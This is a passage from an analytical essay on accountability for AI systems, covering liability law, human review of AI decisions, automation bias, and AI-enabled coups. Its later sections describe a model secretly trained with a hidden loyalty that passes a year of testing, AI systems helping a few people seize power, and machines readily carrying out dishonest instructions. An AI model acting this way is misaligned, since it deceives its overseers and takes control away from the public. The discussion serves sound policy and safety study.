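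The modern doctrine of command responsibility addresses Murphy's worry. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her "effective command and control, or effective authority and control". This applies only if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose Congolese militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate his troops from another country.

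Criminal law is stricter about control than civil law because a conviction condemns someone and may send them to prison, rather than just making them pay damages. Strict liability crimes exist, but most are minor, such as selling bad meat.

| Practice | What the person may be unable to control | What the person can control, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The accident | Whether to keep the lion, before it escapes |
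| Vicarious liability | The employee's act | Hiring, training and duties beforehand, and dismissal afterwards |
| Ministerial responsibility | Officials' decisions | Policy beforehand, and inquiries and reforms afterwards |
| Dog handling | Whom the dog bites | Training and place beforehand, and often the leash at the time |
| Command responsibility | Each soldier's act | The troops' general conduct at the time, and punishment afterwards |

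Command responsibility doesn't fit autonomous weapons well, even where the commander has plenty of control. It makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, and as the title of Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article puts it, a weapon is no subordinate. When Bo (2025) surveyed the question in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects prosecutors to focus on people who failed to supervise such systems.

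Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks an accountability gap would matter only if it were larger than the one armies already have. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian car for a tank usually commits no crime, so Heller sees no reason to worry if a machine makes the same mistake less often. Bo answers that the existing gap is partly a choice, since the law concentrates on intended harm and governments rarely want to investigate unintended harm. This is a good argument against leaving the law as it is, but it doesn't show that a careful commander deserves prison for a machine's mistake.

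### What AI companies must answer for

California's Assembly Bill 316, signed on 13 October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". As Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, this applies to everyone from the developer of a model to a company that merely uses it and may have little idea how it works.

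The ban doesn't create strict liability, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Suppose a letting agency tells its AI agent to cut costs, and in January the AI cancels a tenant's heating. The pipes burst and ruin her furniture. The agency can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the AI doing such a thing. A jury might not believe this argument.

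In May 2025, the Assembly committee cited another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. The legislature later added the provision that protects evidence of foreseeability. Matthias had argued in programmers' defence that they could neither control nor predict a learning machine, and the final law leaves the second part of that defence open. The committee also called the banned defence "theoretical", since no one seemed to have used it in California and it probably wouldn't have worked.

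There seems to be no published ruling that applies AB 316 yet, though California has suitable cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and they rely on ordinary product liability. In April, a federal judge let another suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The judge was deciding whether the suit had to give way to a similar one in state court, so his ruling didn't apply AB 316.

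The European Union (2024) went further with Directive 2024/2853, which replaces its 1985 product liability rules and covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

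The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". The maker of Matthias's lift therefore couldn't escape liability merely by saying that the lift had learned to strand people on its own. The executive who missed his meeting would still get no compensation, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

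Manufacturers keep one defence that bears on control. They aren't liable if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what the most advanced knowledge available would have revealed, whether or not the company had it. When an AI system does something new, courts will have to decide what counts as the defect. The defence will nearly always fail if the defect is the system's general capacity for surprising behaviour, because every developer already knows about that, but it might succeed quite often if the defect is the particular behaviour. Member states can remove the defence for some products.

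The European Union also ties liability to control after a sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose later, but not if the defect came from software, or from missing safety updates, within its control. The ability to supply updates counts as control. This rule is sensible, but a company might reduce its liability for later problems by giving up its ability to update a product, which regulators would not want to encourage.

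The directive requires companies to give some explanation as well as payment. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Germany's version also lets courts order disclosure from suppliers and market regulators (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, five days before the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The directive is too new for any court to have applied it to an AI system. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting on a similar change until January 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

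The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who sue over someone's fault, for example when a bank's AI system discriminates against them. If they proved the fault, courts could often have presumed that it caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That leaves such cases to national law. In September 2026 Italy introduced its own presumption of causation and allowed victims to sue insurers directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive EU rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

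### Volunteering to answer

People also take responsibility when no law makes them. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that even a very sorry bystander doesn't. Williams called this agent-regret, meaning regret about something one has done oneself. Friends will rightly tell the driver he wasn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

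Agent-regret shows that a person's connection with what they cause goes beyond blame. It is less clear that agent-regret applies to an engineer whose system makes its own choices. The driver was at the wheel, whereas the engineer may be more like the mother of a grown man who has robbed a bank. The mother may be ashamed and may visit his victims, but we wouldn't think badly of her if she didn't.

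In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf goes beyond feelings and describes an unnamed virtue, a readiness to take responsibility for the consequences of what one does even when they were partly bad luck. A guest who accidentally breaks a vase should offer to replace it, and something would be wrong with a guest who instead calmly explained that he had been as careful as anyone could expect. The head of an AI company could show the same virtue by meeting the families of people her product harmed, answering their questions and paying them without waiting for a lawsuit.

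Wolf compares this virtue to generosity, which limits its support for the fourth condition. The host may hope that the guest will offer, but hoping for an offer doesn't entitle the host to demand one. In an accountable relationship, the forum is entitled to demand an account, so humans who answered for AI systems only when they felt generous wouldn't be accountable.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener thinks that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI system, before or after it occurs. They can do this in much the same way as they create obligations by promising and give permissions by consenting, just by saying the right words. Once they have done so, they have a duty to answer for the harm, and others may insist that they do.

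Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens earlier suggested that military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But nobody can become blameworthy by volunteering. A man who offers to go to prison for his brother's burglary doesn't become guilty of it. Kiener rejects their proposal and claims only that a volunteer can become answerable. This avoids the problem because answering for something doesn't imply that one did wrong.

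His view still needs limits. A passer-by can't become answerable for the automatic ferry that hit the pier just by saying he is, because he has no access to the ship's records and no say in whether the company runs another one. A company could also pay someone harmless to volunteer. The volunteer should therefore have a real connection to the system, and the forum should be able to refuse an unsuitable one. If nobody suitable volunteers, nobody is answerable. Governments can avoid this by making the promise part of a job. Anyone who became health minister would then agree to answer for the planner, whoever had installed it.

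### When the harm is bigger than the company

Money is a poor way to hold a company to account for harm that it could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion wants to release an AI system that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion.

If the disaster happens, the company can lose no more than it has, so it expects to pay at most

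0.001 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion.

It therefore bears a tenth of the expected harm. Suppose that further tests would cost $300 million and halve the risk. They would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so they are worth doing. But they would save the company only $50 million in expected payments, so a company that cared only about profit would skip them. Stricter liability rules wouldn't change this, because in this example the company already pays everything it owns.

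The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that people who are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay what a court orders, tend to take too little care and do too many dangerous things. They also have little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would cover debts they could never pay anyway. In this example, full cover would cost at least $1 billion but spare the company an expected loss of only $0.1 billion.

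The EU directive forbids member states from capping liability, but bankruptcy still limits how much victims can collect. The directive also allows states to set up schemes to compensate victims whose claims fail because the company is insolvent. These schemes would help the victims but would give companies no extra reason to be careful, because somebody else would pay.

If everyone dies, no court will be left to make the company pay damages. Its executives would die too, which gives them a good reason to be cautious, but that reason has nothing to do with accountability. Each executive would also bear only a tiny share of the loss, one life out of about eight billion.

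Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, suggests making companies pay for such risks before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, even if the company wasn't malicious or reckless. He would also require companies to insure themselves against the harm their systems might do.

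Suppose that the flaw behind the 0.1% risk also has a 5% chance of causing a near miss in which the system shuts a port for a week and does $200 million of damage. The company's expected payments fall $0.9 billion short of the expected harm. To make up the difference, a court would have to add punitive damages of

$0.9 billion ÷ 0.05 = $18 billion.

The company can afford that, and the prospect of paying it would make the extra tests worthwhile if they also made the near miss less likely. But if the chance of a near miss were only 0.5%, the sum would be $180 billion, more than the company is worth.

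American courts would probably object even to the $18 billion, which is ninety times the damage to the port. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Judges would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and experts disagree wildly about that. A company might also reduce its bill by preventing or hiding the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

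The charge would have to be much larger to cover the risk of extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, close to what US agencies use when they assess safety rules, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is then an expected harm of $80 billion. If the court could charge for that harm only after a near miss, and the near miss had a 5% chance of happening, the charge would have to be $1.6 trillion. Some dangerous systems might also produce no near miss first, so the court would have no occasion to impose the charge.

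Mandatory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, because an insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a company's safety tests. But no insurer could pay a trillion dollars, so insurers would be judgment-proof too and might set premiums too low. Shavell regards inability to pay as a reason to regulate safety directly, and for the largest risks he is surely right, because a regulator can require the $300 million of tests whatever the company is worth.

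### Is this only control at an earlier date?

A sceptic could reply that all these examples involve control. The man could have not kept a lion, and the AI company could have kept its system in the laboratory. On this view, liability works only by making people use their control earlier, when they decide whether to build or deploy something.

This must be right as an account of deterrence, since a penalty can't influence a decision that someone has already made. Lawmakers seem to agree. In Italy it is now a crime to omit required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system if this endangers life. A person can commit or avoid that crime without controlling what the system does. The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects fits the same pattern, because a company can't fix a flaw in advance if it had no way to find it.

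Besides deterring harm, accountability can compensate the people who are harmed. Suppose a company runs every worthwhile test and releases a system that saves many lives but kills someone. Nobody wishes the company had decided differently. Strict liability would still make it pay the victim's family, so that they don't bear the whole loss from a system that benefited many others.

Or suppose the health minister resigns, and the day after her successor takes office, a parliamentary committee asks him why the ward closed in the winter. He didn't choose the planner and never had any control over the closure. He can still be required to find out what happened, explain it, and say whether he would keep the system. The sceptic can rightly point out that the ministry had control even though he didn't. So accountability attached to an office usually requires someone in the institution to have made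 a choice at some point, but that person doesn't have to be the one who answers for it.

The third and fourth conditions also remain distinct despite the sceptic's point. The third is about whether humans can still direct or stop AI systems, and even a careful decision to release one doesn't give anyone that ability afterwards. If a court fines a company for releasing a system that nobody can recall, the fine might make the next company more cautious, but it wouldn't let anyone recall the system.

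## People who approve decisions they do not make

After the ward in the mountain town closed, the health minister might promise that an official must approve every future decision the hospital planner makes. The official could refuse to close a ward, so the ministry would have operational control. He would also have signed the order, so the woman would have somebody to question. Companies like this arrangement too. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve changes that junior colleagues make with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

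The official can give the woman a real answer if, before he signs, he reads the file, checks whether the mountain road stays passable in snow and asks the planner for alternatives. He can then explain why he agreed. But if he has learned that the planner is nearly always right, he may sign without reading, and in practice he would never use his power to stop a closure. Psychologists call people's tendency to trust a machine's output when they ought to check it "automation bias".

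### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can play a similar part in automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may take most of the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This can protect the reputation of the technology, and often of those who designed and managed it, without anyone planning it.

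One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators how much was left, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on their instrument readings. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

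### A death in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with a fatal crash that was still under investigation when she wrote it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Her job was to take over if the car made a mistake. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

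*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, reconstructs the last few seconds. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly so that the operator could take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car wouldn't use it just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar might interfere with the test equipment.

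That left Vasquez, who had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at work messages on a different phone.

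Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

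Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family two weeks after the crash (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the question of criminal charges to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

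Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had enough control to prevent the death, and she was to blame for watching her phone while driving on a public road, whatever Uber had done. But the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", when Uber had recently given her a second. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing causes. It also noted that people are very bad at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as the failures get rarer. A company that relies on someone to do this alone for hours can expect her attention to lapse.

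Uber was held accountable in some ways. Federal investigators questioned it and published their findings, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and the company changed its procedures. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges. She and the managers who had removed her colleague could both be to blame, but because of the prosecutors' decisions, the managers' responsibility went largely unexamined in court.

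### Fourteen seconds per decision

Vasquez had one car to watch. Officials who approve an AI system's decisions may have thousands of cases. Suppose the hospital planner makes 10,000 decisions a day and the ministry employs five people to review them for eight hours each. They have

5 × 8 × 3,600 = 144,000 seconds,

or 14.4 seconds per decision, if nobody stops for lunch. That is long enough to read a short summary and click a button. To spend five minutes on each decision, the ministry would need 105 reviewers. If it kept the original five, they could examine 480 decisions a day properly and would have to let the other 9,520 through.

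Hasty review can also do harm, even when the reviewers look busy and independent. Suppose the planner gets 1% of its decisions wrong, which is 100 a day. The reviewers catch half of these mistakes but also overrule 1% of the 9,900 good decisions. They miss 50 errors and add 99, so patients suffer 149 bad decisions a day instead of 100.

Some reviewers have had far less than 14 seconds. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*. At that rate, one doctor could deny 24,000 claims in a working day. The article argues that the general problem arises because a computer can produce another decision at almost no cost, but a person still has to spend time on a case to account for the decision.

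A doctor who has spent 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim can't explain why that patient should go without treatment. At most, she can defend the rule the software applied, which would meet the system claim but not the decision claim. Others can fairly ask her why she approved a decision she hadn't examined. They should also question whoever set the pace, since she may have had no power to slow it down.

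### How much the reviewer decides

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. The measure is how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's recommendation is known. The person has added nothing if the outcome can be predicted exactly from the recommendation, and has determined everything if the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

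In a simple case where the machine recommends and the human decides, their formula is

human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z),

where Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final decision. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision that goes one way with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This equals 1 when both results are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains after we learn the recommendation.

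Suppose a machine recommends refusing half of all applications for a disability benefit. The reviewer follows 98% of its recommendations, whether they are to refuse or to approve. Half of all applications still end in refusal, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, there is only a 2% chance of a surprise, so

H(Z|Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14.

The reviewer's share is therefore about 14%. It is larger than 2% because entropy weights rare surprises heavily. If she follows only 80% of the recommendations, her share rises to about 72%.

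Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every shot. They assumed the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the machine was. When the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, her share fell below 20%, because a sensible operator would usually follow its advice. Time pressure aside, her share was the same whether the weapon waited for her permission or fired unless she stopped it. They concluded that a demand to keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

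This is a useful warning, but a high score doesn't show that anybody is reviewing well. Suppose the machine is right about 80% of the applications, and its errors are spread evenly between refusals and approvals. One reviewer finds every mistake and changes nothing else. She overrules 20% of the recommendations, scores 72%, and every applicant gets the right decision. Her colleague never opens a file and overrules 20% at random. He also scores 72%, but he mostly spoils good decisions:

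| How often a reviewer follows the machine | Human share | Correct decisions if the overrides are random |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 80% |
| 98% of the time | 14% | 79% |
| 80% of the time | 72% | 68% |
| Half the time | 100% | 50% |

Douer and Meyer's score measures a reviewer's causal influence, as they intended. A reviewer who flips a coin for every applicant would get the top score, while a careful reviewer who checks a faultless machine would score zero, although she would have caught any mistake it made. Judging whether a reviewer is worth employing would require counting the errors she catches and the errors she adds. The score is also an average over many cases, so an applicant can't use it to find out who was responsible for her refusal.

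### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly couldn't do what the policies expected of them. The policies also made flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who used the algorithms. Later research has mostly supported his view of human reviewers, though it has also shown when they help.

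Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The wrong suggestions swayed many of these radiologists even though they had the scan in front of them, as a reviewer should.

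*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for a stronger form of this, in which people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a pen and a notebook cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

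Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, those with the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than those without it when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, presumably on questions where they had consulted it. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved performance, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate.

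Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable. If the gains and losses stayed the same, trusting it would have improved their results on average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Most modern AI systems would easily exceed that accuracy on such puzzles. But a reviewer's job is to catch the remaining errors, and someone who sensibly trusts a good system will miss many of them.

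The participants were solving puzzles with little at stake, but people may not take more care when lives are at risk. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to an article in The Straits Times.

### Asking for results without asking how

Before anyone approves a system's decision, somebody tells the system what to aim for, and that person may find it convenient to be vague. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by having people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more if they reported a higher number.

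In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported a number themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting it, about three quarters were honest. When they only told the machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, 12 to 16% were honest. In that version, they could get the extra money from misreporting without telling the machine to lie. Machines were also often more willing than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

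The sums were small, and the experiments did not test what happens when a reviewer checks the machine's work. But they show how people can have control over a decision without being accountable for it, even inside one office. A minister could tell the hospital planner to "prioritise savings" and leave an official to approve what it suggests. If the planner proposes closing the ward and the official signs, both the minister and the official have had some control over the closure. But when the woman asks why it happened, each can blame the other, because the minister can say that she never ordered it and the official can say that he followed expert advice.

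### Review that could work

Human review may still work under better conditions. The five reviewers who had 14.4 seconds per case might do well with 480 cases, a medical file and a rule protecting them from penalties for saying no. Defenders of review can reasonably object that critics mostly test it under bad conditions.

Uber changed those conditions after the Tempe crash. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought the second operator and the cameras began to address the failures in oversight. Uber also cut the maximum test speed to 25 miles per hour and improved the software, so a better safety record wouldn't show which of these changes had worked.

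There is more direct evidence that reviewers do better if they think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI system's advice to 199 people. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than people who got the advice immediately, with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its staff choose the software may end up with the least effective design.

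In Douer and Meyer's model, people also need something the machine lacks, such as another source of evidence or better judgment, to contribute much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. An official who has visited the mountain town may know that its road closes in January, so her approval is worth more than that of someone who has only the planner's summary.

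Reviewers can also lose the skills that made them useful. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same months may have contributed to the drop. Airlines take the same danger seriously and encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then. The ministry could have its officials decide some cases before they see the planner's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and show the ministry how often they disagree with the planner.

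Authority to refuse is the hardest condition to check from outside. An official may formally have it but lose her promotion if she uses it. Green wanted agencies to have evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The ministry could copy a method from airports, which insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether screeners notice. It could insert deliberate mistakes into the planner's recommendations and cancel any that an official approves. If officials caught only three out of twenty, the minister could no longer honestly tell the woman that somebody checks every decision.

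## Control without accountability

Suppose that in 2061 the country with the closed ward elects a new prime minister. She moves the hospital planner, the police drones and the courts' filing system into her own office, where they follow all her orders, including orders to stop. She postpones the next election because of a flood, and eventually stops mentioning it. The filing system rejects any case against the government. She isn't cruel, and when a letter about the mountain town upsets her, she reopens the maternity ward within days. But the woman who lost her child still can't ask anyone why it closed, and nobody could stop the prime minister from closing it again.

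No AI system has escaped in this country, and a human can stop any of them in a second. It is less clear whether humanity controls them. "Humanity has walked on the Moon" is true because twelve people have done it, but "humanity can read" would be false if only twelve people could. If "humanity controls its AI systems" is like the sentence about the Moon, the prime minister's control is enough to make it true. But people who campaign for human control would hardly be satisfied with control by her alone. They want people in general to have a say, which is collective control, and ten million people have lost their say. So the country meets the third condition of the four-part claim and fails the second.

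A company could rule in the same way. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that whichever company or country controls superintelligence might grow into something like a world government, since a company's board would decide whom the systems obey. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa point out in The Indian Express that voters can remove a government, but AI companies make many of their most important decisions where citizens cannot see or influence them.

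Even collective control doesn't guarantee accountability. Imagine the country has no prime minister and decides everything by referendum. Six million people vote to close small maternity wards and three million vote against. The citizens have full collective control, but the woman still has nobody to question. No voter owes her an explanation, and the secret ballot exists partly so that nobody can demand one.

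### Why rulers have needed other people

On 13 March 1920, rebel soldiers marched into Berlin and made a right-wing official named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Trade unions called a general strike, which cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity, and many civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders. The central bank wouldn't give him money, and he gave up after four days.

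Kapp had soldiers, but he couldn't govern without thousands of people who hadn't joined him. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems could let a few people seize power by removing this kind of dependence, which is also central to *Gradual Disempowerment*. According to the paper, the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and it could happen in an established democracy. The paper focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers.

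The report identifies three risk factors, one of which is that AI systems could be loyal to a particular leader. Soldiers in many countries swear an oath to a constitution, and some would refuse because of that oath if a president ordered them to arrest judges. An AI system could instead carry out the order for anyone who had the president's password.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose an executive secretly trains a model to serve him, and the army buys it. A general tests it for a year, and it follows every order she gives, including the order to stop. She and everyone who questions her about it believe that she has operational control, but the executive has it.

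The third factor is exclusive access. If a few people have a system that can plan a coup and break into the army's computers, and their opponents have nothing comparable, the coup may succeed before anyone can respond. This danger depends on the size of their lead. If five companies had equally good systems and one company's system was used for a coup, the other four could help defend the government.

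A little arithmetic shows why it matters how many people a ruler needs. Suppose a president can't carry out an unlawful order without twenty officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If AI systems replace eighteen of the officials and always obey, the chance rises to 0.9² = 81%. The calculation assumes that officials decide independently, but real officials watch one another and tend to refuse together or not at all. Some can also be replaced. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him and sent them anyway.

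Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than officials are. Ten thousand copies will probably all make the same choice about whether to fire on a crowd, so whoever trains the model may decide in advance what a whole army does. This makes the model's training a much better target for a plotter than any general, but careful training could also produce an army more reluctant to join a coup than any human army.

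Forethought's essay therefore recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also suggests limits on what even senior executives can access, military AI from several suppliers, and oversight by more than one branch of government.

A system that refuses unlawful orders gives its owner less operational control, and in this case that protects collective control. The prime minister could not have kept power if her police drones had stopped working for her when her term ended. People who want AI systems to obey humans therefore need to consider which humans the systems should obey. But a system that can refuse is risky too, because it may misread the law and disobey a government that has done nothing wrong. It would be safer if it only refused, like a soldier who puts down his rifle, and left a court to decide whether the order was lawful.

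### When a ruler has a reason to behave

The economist Robert Barro (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) modelled elections as a way to control politicians who care mainly about themselves. In the simplest version, a ruler behaves well if

p × V > g,

where g is what she would gain from misconduct, V is the value to her of staying in office, and p is the chance that misconduct will cost her the office.

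Suppose an official could steal something worth 10 to her, and staying in office is worth 20. If the chance of being removed for stealing is 0.8, her expected loss is 16, so she doesn't steal. If the chance is 0.3, her expected loss is only 6, so she does. She is indifferent at 0.5.

This version assumes that an honest ruler keeps her job. Suppose instead that voters remove a thief 80% of the time but, because they can't reliably tell who is stealing, also remove an honest ruler 50% of the time. Honesty then raises her chance of staying in office by only 30 percentage points, which is worth 6 to her, less than the 10 she could steal. Voters can remove rulers often and still fail to deter theft if they don't know what those rulers have done.

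AI could help a ruler avoid removal, either by hiding what she does or by ignoring the result of an election. It could also make her removal more likely by helping citizens discover what she hides. Forethought's essay proposes giving citizens superintelligent advisers, and a good adviser might notice a false figure deep in a long budget.

AI may also make the office more valuable. If it is worth 200 to the ruler instead of 20, a 6% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 12, which is enough to deter her from stealing 10. But she also has much more reason to spend money on reducing that chance, and systems that always obey her are the best thing she could spend it on. If the chance falls to zero, the risk of losing office no longer deters her from stealing, however much she values it.

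Voters in this model look at how things have gone and then keep the ruler or remove her. They can impose the consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability, but they don't get to question the ruler or hear her explain and justify what she did. The woman from the mountain town might help to vote a government out without ever learning why her ward had closed.

The model is even less useful against the prime minister who reopened the ward. She doesn't want to steal anything, so there is no misconduct for an election to deter.

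### The kind prime minister

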